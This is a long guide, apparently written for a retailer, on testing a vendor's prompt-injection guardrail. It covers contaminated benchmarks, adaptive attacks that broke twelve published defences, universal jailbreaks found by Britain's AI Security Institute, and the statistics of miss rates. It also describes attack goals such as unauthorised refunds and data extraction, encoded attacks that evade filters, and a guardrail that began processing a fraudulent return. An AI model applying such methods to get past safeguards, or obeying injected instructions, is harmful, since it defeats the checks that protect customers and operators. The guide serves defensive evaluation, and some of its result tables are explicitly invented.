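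However, invented look-alikes may be too easy. One of Shire and Kim's detectors had an F1 score above 0.98, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms, but it still blocked about a third of a set of harmless prompts on security-related subjects from public sources. When they trained their detectors on additional look-alikes, false alarms almost disappeared on the invented prompts but remained common on the public ones. A vendor that trained its detector the same way could get much better results on a tester's invented cases than in use. Half of the retailer's look-alikes should therefore come from its own past conversations, with the personal details replaced. Shire and Kim chose their prompts to provoke errors, so their result doesn't estimate the rate of false alarms in everyday use, and neither will the retailer's test with 500 look-alikes.

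Controls can also flag harmless text generated by software. One detector in Liu's study, PIGuard, gave its highest possible attack score to a tool's message confirming a password change. Another, from Protect AI, flagged 1.2% of ordinary business emails but 66.9% of the harmless tool outputs in τ-bench. A tester who checked it only on emails would have approved a control that interrupted most of the desk's work. The retailer's legitimate test requests run through the whole application, so the control also checks the order tool's results.

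### Why public attack collections overstate performance

Downloading attacks from public collections would take much less work than creating new ones, and it would let readers compare one test with another. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) adds that public collections reduce the influence of the researchers' own ideas about how an attack should sound. But each collection covers only part of the grid. According to *Confidently Wrong* (2026), the deepset collection supplies direct injections, BIPIA supplies indirect ones, and NotInject supplies harmless prompts containing words that attackers often use. Combining collections is also awkward because existing ones classify risks inconsistently, as *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out.

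A more serious problem is that vendors can download the same collections and train on them. Even a vendor that keeps some prompts out of training to use for testing may get an inflated score. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compares two ways of testing classifiers trained on 18 collections. The usual method holds back some prompts from every collection, while the alternative holds back one entire collection at a time. The usual method gave results 8.0 to 16.5 points higher on AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random attack above a random harmless prompt. Many of the collections contained only attacks or only harmless text, so a classifier could do well by recognising the collection. In a separate experiment, a classifier identified the source collection correctly 96.6% of the time.

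#### Young's test of ten guardrails

Guardrail models can be much less accurate on new prompts than on published ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten publicly available models, from Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA, Alibaba and others, on 1,445 prompts in 21 attack categories. These models classify requests as safe or harmful, which is a broader task than detecting injections. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, 85.3%, but it scored 91.0% on prompts from public collections and only 33.8% on prompts written for the study. Accuracy also fell for the other eight models in the comparison, by 6.5 points for IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B and up to 45.6 points for WildGuard-7B.

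Only 145 of the prompts were new. Young gives a margin of error of 8.2 points for them, which is far too small to explain a fall of 57 points. The mixture of cases is a bigger concern: the public part contained 800 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones, and the new part 135 harmful and only 10 harmless. (Young's list of sources adds up to 1,545 prompts, apparently because it includes 100 harmless ones that the results leave out.) A guardrail that allows nearly everything scores higher on the public part than on the new one, even if it catches the same share of attacks in both.

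Young's totals allow a rough correction for the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. Qwen3Guard classified 49 of the 145 new prompts correctly. It caught between 29% and 36% of the harmful new prompts, depending on how many of the 10 harmless ones were among those 49. It caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts, so its reported fall reflects a real drop in detection. Young also reports a fall of 26 points for Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B, but that model caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones, so its fall comes almost entirely from the different mix of harmful and harmless prompts.

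The labels are also open to dispute. The new prompts labelled for refusal appear to include a question about which household chemicals one should never mix and a customer's plea for a late refund because their grandmother had died. A shop may have a rule about late refunds, but a general guardrail has no reason to treat the plea as harmful. Young reports that the people who labelled the prompts agreed closely, but that doesn't establish that Alibaba or Meta designed their guardrails to block such requests.

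Young infers from the size of the gap that the developers trained their guardrails on the public test prompts (contamination). No search of the training data backs this inference, and Young acknowledges that a difference in style or subject could also explain the result. The styles did differ, since many public prompts asked openly for something harmful, whereas 75 of the new ones presented the request as research or corporate work. Young wrote only English prompts that seemed likely to succeed, and sent each one once as a single message. The result is good evidence that a high score on public prompts may not carry over to other attacks, but only weak evidence that contamination is the cause.

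NVIDIA's guardrail answered the prompt instead of classifying it in 13.6% of its responses, and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B did so in 11.1%. When one prompt proposed a role-play about a special customer with unlimited returns, NVIDIA's guardrail began to process the return. The tester should decide beforehand how to count a control that gives no verdict, and the sensible rule is to count a miss if the application then lets the attack through. Young also varied the instructions given to five of the guardrails. Qwen3Guard's accuracy changed by one point at most, but that of Google's ShieldGemma-2B changed by almost 21, so the tester should record the instructions as part of the system under test.

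#### What later studies add

Nobody seems to have repeated Young's test on the same prompts. The closest follow-up is Liu's, which concerns injection detectors and includes the search of the training data that Young's lacked. When set to flag 1% of harmless texts, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the BIPIA injections but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, a simulated environment for agents with tools. Its published training data contained 1,116 texts from BIPIA, including 65 of the 75 text attacks in the half that BIPIA sets aside for training. But the 95.1% counts only attacks from the other half, none of which were in the data, so PIGuard hadn't memorised them. Counting both halves raised the figure only to 97.9%. PIGuard had probably learned what BIPIA's emails and tables look like with an attack inside them.

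Liu found more support for this explanation in τ-bench. PIGuard's developers had trained it on 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in product names, though only as short, separate prompts. It caught 52.1% of the outputs containing those 53 instructions and 55.8% of the outputs containing the nine it had never seen. Nine instructions are a small sample, but training on the attack text evidently gave PIGuard no great advantage. The detector that did best in both simulated environments had developers who trained it on texts resembling tool outputs, and Liu found no data shared between the detector and the environments.

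If Liu is right, a sound test requires both rewording public attacks and placing new attacks in the retailer's own articles and order records, because the surrounding text affects what a detector catches.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger drop for Protect AI's detector, from an F1 score of 1.000 on a set that overlapped with public data to 0.000 on 200 prompts new to it. The paper takes this as evidence of memorisation. But the second set came from a collection of harmful requests, not injections, so a detector built to find injections may have been tested on the wrong task.

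A buyer can seldom settle the question by looking at the training data. *TRACE* (2026) lists 13 guardrail models, eight of which were trained partly or wholly on their developers' in-house data. The retailer's tester should assume that the vendor has trained on every well-known collection, and should write most of the cases from scratch.

### Secret and published cases

Young withheld the detailed attack templates to prevent misuse. That is understandable, but other researchers can't rerun the new prompts or check their labels. Readers likewise have to trust a tester who keeps everything secret. The vendor can't examine the cases it supposedly missed, and nobody can rule out that the tester dropped or changed some after seeing the results.

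Publishing every test case lets vendors adapt their controls to the published attacks. Ming and colleagues report that Sangfor can adapt its guardrail to a new threat in 16 to 24 hours. That is a company's account of its own system, but if it is roughly right, a published attack may be useless for testing within days.

A reasonable compromise is to take about 20% of the base attacks from public collections and write the rest, publishing about 30% of the total with the report and keeping the other 50% secret. The public attacks allow comparison with other tests. Readers can rerun the published new attacks and judge how realistic they are. The tester assigns new attacks to the published and secret portions at random, so that the published ones are representative of the secret ones. All versions of a base attack must stay in the same portion, because publishing a plain version would reveal the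 content of a secret encoded version. To avoid the problem in Young's comparison, each portion should have the same mixture of goals and forms, and the report should compare attacks only with other attacks.

The tester can also prove that the secret cases did not change. Shire and Kim fix their test files in advance and publish a checksum for each, a short code that anyone can compute from the file and that changes if any character in the file changes. If the retailer's tester publishes checksums before the first attack, an independent reviewer can later read the secret files in confidence and confirm that they are the originals.

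Test cases are hard to keep secret when the control runs in the vendor's cloud, because every case the tester sends reaches the vendor's computers. Under the retailer's plan, the vendor then has two days to tune the product before the second run, and it could find the missed attacks in its logs and train on them. The contract should forbid this, and the tester should have a way to detect it.

### The retailer's cases

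The tester writes or adapts 475 base attacks, of which 95 come from public collections, 140 are new and will appear with the report, and 240 stay secret. Refunds and customers' data get the most cases because they can cost the retailer the most. In the table, 60 × 5 means 60 base attacks in five forms. Attacks in product names come in only four forms because a product name is too short to spread an attack over.

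| Attacker's goal | Customer's message | Seller's article | Product name | Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unauthorised refund | 60 × 5 = 300 | 60 × 5 = 300 | 25 × 4 = 100 | Untested |
| Another customer's data | 60 × 5 = 300 | 60 × 5 = 300 | 25 × 4 = 100 | Untested |
| A false or harmful reply | 40 × 5 = 200 | 40 × 5 = 200 | 15 × 4 = 60 | Untested |
| Unrelated work | 40 × 5 = 200 | 40 × 5 = 200 | 10 × 4 = 40 | Untested |
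| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 0 |

The tester judges the vendor's claim on the 2,000 attacks in the first two columns of figures. The 300 attacks in product names were added to the plan and count only towards the retailer's own requirement. With 60 cases or fewer for each combination of entry point, goal and form, the tester can discover that the control fails badly on, say, encoded demands for refunds, but can't establish a failure rate as low as 1% for that combination.

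The output tests and the look-alikes need their own cases. Each output test has legitimate counterparts that the control should let through, because otherwise a control that removed every address would score well.

| Set | Should be stopped | Should pass |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared replies with customers' details | 100 with a stranger's canary | 100 with the customer's own details |
| The same question from two accounts | 100 from a stranger | 100 from the customer who ordered |
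| Two sessions | 50 with different customers | 50 with one customer returning |
| Series of harmless-looking questions | 30 that reveal a secret | 30 of the same length that don't |
| Replies that a program will interpret | 70 with forbidden content | 70 with ordinary links and formatting |
| Look-alikes: security texts and quoted scams | – | 100 |
| Look-alikes: order, tracking and gift-card numbers | – | 100 |
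| Look-alikes: honest articles full of instructions | – | 100 |
| Look-alikes: mixed-language requests | – | 100 |
| Look-alikes: long contracts and warranties | – | 60 |
| Look-alikes: complaints and pleas for exceptions | – | 40 |

To check whether the vendor has tuned its control to the test, the tester writes 40 more base attacks than the grid requires, half for messages and half for articles. Before the first run, the tester picks 40 of all the base attacks at random and sets them aside. Each has five forms, which makes 200 cases, and the tester sends these to the vendor's computers only after the tuning ends. If the tuned control does much worse on them than on similar cases from the first run, the vendor has probably used its logs from that run, and the retailer should rely on the lower figure.

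## Testing against attackers who adapt

The tester writes all 2,000 of the retailer's injections before sending any. If the control blocks one, the tester records the block and moves on to the next, whereas a real attacker would change the message and send it again. Even a newly written set therefore measures resistance only to attacks devised without seeing how this control responds.

In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises each attempt in response to how the control behaves. A test that uses only fixed attacks can miss weaknesses that an adaptive attacker would find. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, without any separate control, in AgentDojo, a simulated environment for agents with tools. AgentDojo's standard injection never worked, but a program that revised its injections, with up to 800 attempts per scenario, succeeded in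 75% of the scenarios.

### How to run an adaptive test

An adaptive attacker tries several attacks, scores how close each came to the goal, and uses the best ones to write the next batch. Nasr and colleagues describe both automated and human attacks as versions of this loop.

The tester first chooses specific tasks for the attacker. For the retailer, the 20 tasks are to obtain refunds on ten particular orders and to extract ten particular customers' canaries. Half the attacks go through customers' messages and half through sellers' articles. Two skilled testers already have 40 hours in the plan to attack the tuned control. The tester adds an automated search with up to 800 attempts per task.

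#### Budget and feedback

The tester should record attempts, hours and money separately, because a program can make hundreds of attempts while a person thinks about one. The attacker's knowledge of the defence also affects the result. One defence that Nasr and colleagues attacked, MELON, runs the model twice and compares its actions. With Meta's Llama 3.3 70B as the model, their search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without information about the defence's design and in 95% with full information.

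Feedback is whatever the attacker learns from each attempt. A customer sees only the assistant's reply. An attacker who has bought the same control to practise on may also see whether it blocked the message and its confidence score. The score helps the attacker tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt.

In the retailer's test, the automated search receives the control's decisions and scores, while the two human testers see only what a customer or seller would see. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human attackers details of the defences, but the retailer's testers have only the vendor's public documentation. The report should therefore present their result as resistance to attackers with that limited knowledge.

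#### Automated search and human testers

In a typical automated search, one language model writes the attacks and another scores the results. The search may find a way to raise the score without achieving the goal. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, it found that repeating a phrase many times raised the score, but this was not meaningful evidence that the defense had been broken. The retailer's tester should use such scores only to guide the search, and a person should check each apparent success against the payment records and canaries.

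People still find attacks that programs miss. Nasr and colleagues compared their automated search with a public competition on 29 scenarios. At least one participant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. But the competition had many people working independently, and the search ran only once per scenario. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two. The retailer's two testers can't replace a crowd, so it makes sense to use the search as well.

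#### Stopping rule and log

Each task ends when an attack reaches its goal and works again in a fresh session, or when the budget runs out. Without this rule, testers may stop when they get discouraged and report the unfinished task as a successful defense. After the first success, the testers try the same attack on the other tasks to see whether it generalizes.

The log should include every failed attempt, because most of an attacker's effort goes into failures. For each attempt, the tester records the time, the account, the exact text, the control's decision at each check, what the attacker could see and what happened in the payment records. Since the log contains working attacks, only a few people should have access to it.

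### Twelve defences and their original claims

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, selected 12 defences of four kinds. Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO add instructions or markings to the model's input. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model to resist attacks. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate filters. Data Sentinel and MELON use a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

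Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive search raised the rate against MetaSecAlign from 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks to 96%. An attacking model that learned from its own results succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers, both of which aim to stop jailbreaks. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but the same method got the protected model to do the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as high as with no defence.

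The four filters are closest to what the retailer is buying. In the table, an attempt is one query to the protected system, and the median covers only scenarios in which the search succeeded. GPT-5 Mini has no column for the fixed attack because the attack never worked on it.

| Filter | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: adaptive search | Median attempts | GPT-5 Mini: adaptive search | Median attempts |
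|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% | 58 |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% | 81 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% | 82 |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% | 45 |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% | 76 |

With Gemini, PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but failed in 71% of scenarios once the attacker could adapt. PIGuard and Protect AI also interfered with legitimate work, each cutting the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%. PromptGuard left that figure almost unchanged, at 72%, but gave little protection. Small differences between the rows mean little. Adaptive attacks on GPT-5 Mini succeeded more often with Protect AI (81%) than without a filter (75%), but the researchers left out some tasks for that detector, and the attacker's search depends partly on luck.

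The automated search received each filter's confidence score and decision. In the competition, more than 500 people tried for $20,000 in prizes, and they beat all 40 challenges. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls and learned whether each attack had worked, but nobody told them which challenges had a defence.

In the competition, 9.3% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded without a filter and 23.8% succeeded with PromptGuard. The filter is unlikely to have helped attackers, so the difference probably comes from who took part and how much they had practised. Participants also earned more for shorter attacks, which encouraged them to resubmit variations of one that already worked. The share of successful submissions in a competition is therefore a poor measure of a control, and it is more useful to know whether anyone succeeded and how many attempts it took.

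Nasr and colleagues left out systems that plan their actions before reading untrusted text, because the attack would have been bound to fail in most of their scenarios. The study therefore doesn't show that every possible defence fails. Such systems suit only some tasks, but refunds may be among them. The retailer could have its assistant choose the refund steps from the customer's request and the order's status before it reads any seller's article.

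### Controls that hide their scores and ban attackers

Attackers get less help from a control on a live website. The retailer's assistant can reply that it is unable to help, without revealing whether the control blocked the message or the model refused. The retailer can also lock an account after several blocked attempts. Both measures should make attacks harder, but Nasr and colleagues did not test by how much.

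Hiding the score is unlikely to be enough. The competition's participants got past the filters without a score, although they saw far more of the agent's behaviour than a shopper would. Model Armor is a commercial product whose inner workings are secret, but the search needed only its outputs.

How well a ban works depends on how hard it is to open a new account. With Gemini, the median successful search took between 21 and 46 attempts, depending on which of the four filters it was up against. If the retailer locked accounts after five blocked messages and the control blocked every failed attempt, an attacker would need roughly five to ten accounts. Opening that many is easy if an account requires only an email address, but much harder if each one requires a different bank card or, for sellers, a registered business.

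Bans are harder to apply to indirect injections. When a poisoned article triggers the control, the request comes from whichever customer asked the question. A rule that counts blocked requests per customer could lock out honest customers and leave the seller's account open. The tester should check which account the retailer's system penalises.

Attackers can also avoid the retailer's bans by practising on their own copy of the control. The tester should therefore run the automated search with full feedback and no bans, then repeat it with scores hidden and bans active. In the second run, the attacker may open new accounts, and the tester logs how many. Replaying the successful attacks from the first run shows whether an attacker who practised elsewhere could succeed on the website at the first attempt.

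### Outside tests of deployed systems

Companies have let outside experts attack the safeguards of some widely used models. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, that it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The answers these attacks extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

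The institute measured how long its experts took to find a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. They took 10 minutes on the first system, using a publicly known weakness. On the second, they needed a new attack and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. This compares only two systems, and the institute found that basic attacks still worked on other recent systems.

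A model's safeguards can also be strong in one area and weak in another. Xander Davies of the institute said in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, that his team needed about five hours to break one model's safeguards on biological misuse but only about 10 minutes to break those on other harmful requests. The institute attributes most of the variation to how much effort companies put into their defences. The retailer could therefore learn little about a model's safeguards on refunds from a vendor's good result on dangerous biology.

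The AI Security Institute continued to find universal jailbreaks in 2026. In February, it announced an automated method for generating them against the best-defended systems. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute's experts needed six hours to find one for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking how well the final version worked.

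The security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's documentation, reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol within its budget. The results don't necessarily conflict, since FAR.AI assembled its attacks from published techniques and may have tested a later version. A reader who knew only FAR.AI's result could easily overestimate the model's resistance to jailbreaks.

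These figures come from specialists attacking a developer's whole set of safeguards. They don't predict how long the retailer's control would last, though they suggest that a few minutes of testing is far too little.

#### Competitions and bounties

A public competition brings in people whose methods a small expert team might not think of. The institute used one, the Agent Security Challenge, to compare models' general ability with their resistance to attack. Ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance, so the retailer shouldn't expect a newer model to make up for a weak control. A more capable model could even make the system easier to attack, because it may be able to interpret a language or encoding that the control can't.

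In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders for each weakness they report. The institute mentions bounties for bypassing safeguards as one way to find attacks that are already spreading online. Bounties are better for finding new attacks over time than for measuring how well a control works, because the company receives the successful attacks but usually has no record of the hours participants spent on failed ones. If nobody reports anything for a month, the control may be strong or the reward may be too small. To get usable figures, the retailer could give participants special accounts on the test copy, log every attempt and report how many people took part.

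### The argument that guardrails can never be complete

An unbroken record of successful attacks suggests that no control stops every attack. Vassilev (2025) claims to prove this in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*. Vassilev works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the paper in May 2026.

Vassilev starts with an ideal AI system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. A policy divides all possible prompts into forbidden and permitted ones. The number of forbidden prompts is infinite because anyone can lengthen one with harmless words. Vassilev represents the guardrails as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof that the program can verify.

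The proof adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that no finite set of rules can prove every true mathematical statement. It follows a version that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974:

1. Choose a number *n* and consider the statement "every program that prints the prompt *x* is longer than *n*". Only finitely many programs have length *n* or less, and each prints at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
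2. Write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs. When the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some *x*, the program prints that *x* and stops.
3. This program needs only about log₂ *n* bits to store the number *n*, plus a fixed amount for its instructions. For a large *n*, it is much shorter than *n*.
4. If the program ever printed a prompt, a program shorter than *n* would have printed it, and the statement that the checker accepted would be false. The checker can therefore never accept a proof of the statement, although the statement is true of infinitely many prompts.

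Vassilev's proof does not support the conclusion that some prompts will get past any policy. The statement it shows to be unprovable is about the length of the programs that print a prompt, not whether the prompt breaks the policy, and a control can block a prompt without proving anything about such programs. A control that blocked every prompt would be finite and would miss no attacks, which contradicts the conclusion as stated. A sound version would have to apply only to controls that also let legitimate requests through, and the proof never uses that condition.

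Vassilev extends the theorem to real systems, which limit prompt length, but this part has another gap. When short programs can print all the forbidden prompts, the statement is false for every one of those prompts. Vassilev counts the checker's failure to verify this false statement as satisfying the theorem, but the theorem requires a true statement that the checker can't verify. There seems to be no published critique of the proof yet.

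The conclusion may still hold for useful controls in practice. Vassilev also argues that ordinary language is ambiguous. A question about how people break banks' encryption may come from a historian, a student or a thief, and the wording may not show which. There are also far too many possible prompts to test. These are better reasons than the proof to doubt that a filter can be complete, and the results of Nasr and colleagues and the AI Security Institute support them.

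Some controls, however, don't have to interpret language. The refund system's checks on the account and the amount are simple comparisons that work regardless of what the model has read. The retailer can therefore reasonably require that no attack in the test produces an unauthorised refund, even if it expects the control that interprets language to miss some injections.

#### What a test can measure if every filter can fail

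Vassilev points out that the proof gives attackers no method for finding a working prompt, and that updates can stop prompts already known to work. In NIST's June 2026 announcement of the paper, he says the aim should be to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have. He recommends constantly searching for weaknesses, updating regularly, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

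An adaptive test can estimate how much effort an attacker needs to break a defence. As Nasr and colleagues say, testing can fail to break a defence but can't prove that it is robust. Still, the retailer learns more when testers fail after 800 attempts and 40 hours than when they fail after one attempt.

The cost of an attack matters relative to what the attacker can gain. Suppose an attack on the refund tool works on any order and takes seven hours of skilled work to find, at $100 an hour. The attacker recovers the $700 after seven refunds of $100. If the retailer takes a week to notice, seven hours of resistance is inadequate. It might be enough for a tool that can only send each customer one $5 voucher. The tester should therefore report both how long an attack took to find and whether it works on other orders.

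### Reporting success as a function of effort

A single attack success rate doesn't show how much effort the attacks took. The tester should instead report how many tasks the attacker had completed after one attempt, ten attempts and so on. The table gives invented results for the automated search on the retailer's 20 tasks. Each count includes the successes in the rows above it.

| Attempts allowed per task | Control off | Control on, full feedback, no bans | Control on, scores hidden, bans active |
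|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| 50 | 15 | 6 | 2 |
| 200 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| 800 | 18 | 11 | 4 |

After one attempt, the control appears to stop every attack. After 50, it has reduced the successes from 15 to 6 against an attacker with full feedback, and to 2 against one working through the website. It delays attackers considerably, but the assistant still fails the retailer's requirement. The small increase in successes between 200 and 800 attempts suggests that this search was producing few new approaches. Nasr and colleagues found that the success rate of their own search usually levelled off after 100 to 200 attempts, yet human attackers succeeded in scenarios where the search had failed.

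Any median number of attempts in the report should include scenarios in which the search failed, counted as "more than 800 attempts". Nasr and colleagues give a median of 82 attempts for PIGuard with GPT-5 Mini, but they leave out those scenarios. The search succeeded in only 49% of scenarios, so the median for all of them is above 800.

Results from human testers need their own entry because one human attempt may take as long as hundreds of automated ones. For the retailer, the testers report how many hours they took to get the first unauthorised refund and how many to find an attack that works on most tasks, along with their experience and knowledge of the control. If they find no attack that works on most tasks, they record "none in 40 hours by two testers".

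The report should also state how much computation the attacks needed, particularly when a defence makes them slower as well as less successful. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) report both success rate and computation for a jailbreak detector they designed. Their best attack with full knowledge of the detector succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation.

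## Counting misses, false alarms and repeated attempts

After the first run, the retailer's tester has a log of thousands of the control's decisions. To compare them with the brochure's 99% and 1%, the tester has to turn them into rates, then work out how much luck could have affected those rates.

Suppose the first run on the default settings gives these invented results. The tester sends 600 demands for unauthorised refunds, half in customers' messages and half in sellers' articles. Tested alone, the control stops 570 and misses 30. In the whole application with the control on, only six attacks end in a refund, because the model does not follow most of the instructions that get past the control. The tester also runs the 5,000 ordinary requests, and the control interrupts 50 of them.

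| Measure | Formula | Retailer's figures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | Attacks let through ÷ attacks that reached the control | 30 ÷ 600 | 5% |
| False-alarm rate | Legitimate requests interrupted ÷ legitimate requests | 50 ÷ 5,000 | 1% |
| Precision | Attacks blocked ÷ everything blocked | 570 ÷ 620 | 92% |
| Attack success rate | Attacks that reached their goal ÷ attacks made | 6 ÷ 600 | 1% |

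The miss rate leaves out attacks that never reached the control, such as a poisoned article that the search didn't return, but the attack success rate includes them because the attacker still tried. In this run, all 600 attacks reached the control.

A vendor could honestly describe these results as 95% protection, or as 99% by including the attacks that only the model resisted.

False alarms need an equally careful definition. SecureIQLab counts a false alarm whenever the control blocks, rewrites, redacts or escalates a legitimate request. The retailer's plan counts only blocks and alterations, so a control that sent every doubtful request to staff would seem to have no false alarms. The tester should report escalations separately.

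### Margins of error

If the tester wrote another 600 attacks of the same sort, the control would probably not miss exactly 30 again. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. It is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 such tests. For a proportion *p* measured on *n* cases, the Wilson interval works well even when *p* is close to 0 or 1:

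(*p* + z²/2*n* ± z√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + z²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + z²/*n*), where z = 1.96

With 570 of 600 attacks blocked, the interval runs from about 93.0% to 96.5%, well below the advertised 99%. A control that missed 1% of attacks would be expected to miss six of the 600, but this one missed 30. The control also fails the retailer's pass criterion, which allows ten misses per 1,000 attacks of each kind, because the refund attacks alone produced 12 misses in messages and 18 in articles.

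The interval accounts only for chance variation in sampling cases from a larger group of similar attacks. It doesn't cover kinds of attack the tester never thought of.

A perfect score also has a margin of error. Suppose a tester sends 300 messages demanding other customers' data, and the control stops them all. A control with a true miss rate of 1% would stop all 300 about 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so the result is still consistent with a true miss rate of about 1%. As a quick rule, if there are no misses in *n* cases, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. A vendor would need about 3,000 attacks without a miss to support a claim that its control stops 99.9% of them.

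The same arithmetic gives the vendor's chance of passing under the plan's criterion. A control with a true miss rate of 1% would pass on direct injections about 58% of the time, and on both kinds of attack only about a third of the time. A control with a true miss rate of 0.5% would pass on both about 97% of the time. To be fairly sure of passing, the vendor therefore needs a product somewhat better than its brochure claims. The retailer also takes a risk, because a control that misses ten of 1,000 attacks in the test could have a true miss rate anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, the retailer could allow no more than four misses per 1,000.

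The test produced 50 false alarms in 5,000 requests, and the plan requires fewer than 50, so the false-alarm claim fails by one request. The confidence interval runs from 0.8% to 1.3%, so the true rate may well be under 1%. The claim still fails because the retailer set the limit in advance, but the tester should describe the claim as unproven rather than false.

#### Percentages without counts

None of these calculations can be done from a percentage alone. F5 (2026) claims that its AI Guardrails product showed "up to 98.4% security efficacy in independent testing", in a sentence that doesn't name the tester or give the number of attacks. A product would score 98.4% if it stopped 63 of 64 attacks (an interval of 91.7% to 99.7%) or 9,840 of 10,000 (98.1% to 98.6%). The words "up to" also suggest that F5 picked the best of several figures.

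Counts also let readers catch mistakes. In its test of Zscaler's web filtering service, NSS Labs reports that the product blocked 311 of 317 exploits (attacks on software flaws), or 99.05%, but 311 of 317 is 98.1%. NSS Labs adds that all the misses were low-severity exploits and that the product blocked 98.26% of the exploits in that group. At that rate, six misses would require about 345 low-severity exploits, more than the whole set contained, while three misses would require about 172. The reported 99.05% is therefore almost certainly right, and the count should be 314.

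The headline score in that test, 98.85%, equals the unweighted average of the block rates for exploits and malware. If NSS Labs calculated it that way, each of the 317 exploits counted about 15 times as much as each of the 4,873 malware samples. Pooling all the cases would give 98.7%. The difference is small here, but it could be large for a control that did well on a big set of easy attacks and badly on a small set of hard ones.

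### Similar cases and repeated runs

The interval of 93.0% to 96.5% assumes 600 independent attacks, but the tester wrote 120 base attacks and put each into five forms. The control may stop all five forms or miss all five, depending on whether it recognises the central demand of the base attack. In the extreme case, where all five forms always have the same result, the tester has only 120 independent results, and the interval widens to between 89.5% and 97.7%.

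The truth is usually somewhere in between. Statisticians describe it with a design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of cases in each group and ρ is the correlation between them. With five forms in each group and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the 600 attacks carry as much information as 200 independent ones. The interval then runs from 91.0% to 97.3%, which is still below the claimed 99%.

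The tester can also estimate the interval from the results by a method called bootstrapping:

1. Draw 120 base attacks at random from the 120 in the test, allowing the same one to come up more than once. Each brings all five of its results with it.
2. Calculate the miss rate for this new set.
3. Repeat both steps 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the rates.

Bootstrapping doesn't work when there are no misses, because every resampled set also has none. In that case, the tester applies the 3/*n* rule to the number of base attacks. The 300 demands for customers' data came from 60 base attacks. If the control always catches or misses all variants of a base attack together, a perfect score is consistent with a true miss rate as high as about 5%, not 1%.

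Misses may also cluster by form. If 24 of the 30 missed refund attacks are encoded, the control misses 20% of encoded attacks (24 of 120) and about 1% of the rest (6 of 480). The overall miss rate of 5% then depends on the tester's decision to give each form an equal share of the attacks. An attacker who discovers the weakness will send only encoded demands, and the control will miss one in five of them.

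Running each attack five times produces 3,000 results from the 600 attacks. Treating these as separate attacks would narrow the interval to between 94.2% and 95.7%, even though the tester wrote only 600. Repeated runs measure how much the same system varies when given the same input. The model generates its words partly at random, and a control that is itself a language model may do the same. Under the plan, the tester therefore judges the claim on the first run alone and reports the others separately.

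### Success within several attempts

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At 5% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 64%.

Real attempts aren't independent, and two imaginary controls illustrate why that matters. Each misses 5% of the 600 attacks in every run. Control A misses the same 30 each time, while control B misses a random set. After five runs, 30 attacks have got past A and about 136 have got past B. After 20 runs, the totals are 30 for A and about 385 for B. The formula is right for B but gives a far too high figure for A, because resending a message that A has blocked never helps the attacker.

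When the chance of success varies from attack to attack, the formula overstates what an attacker gains by repeating a message. It can understate what an attacker gains by learning from each failure, as the adaptive searches did. Account bans can make it overstate the attacker's chances, since they may end the attempts before the tenth message. The retailer can't determine from a single-attempt rate which of these effects is largest.

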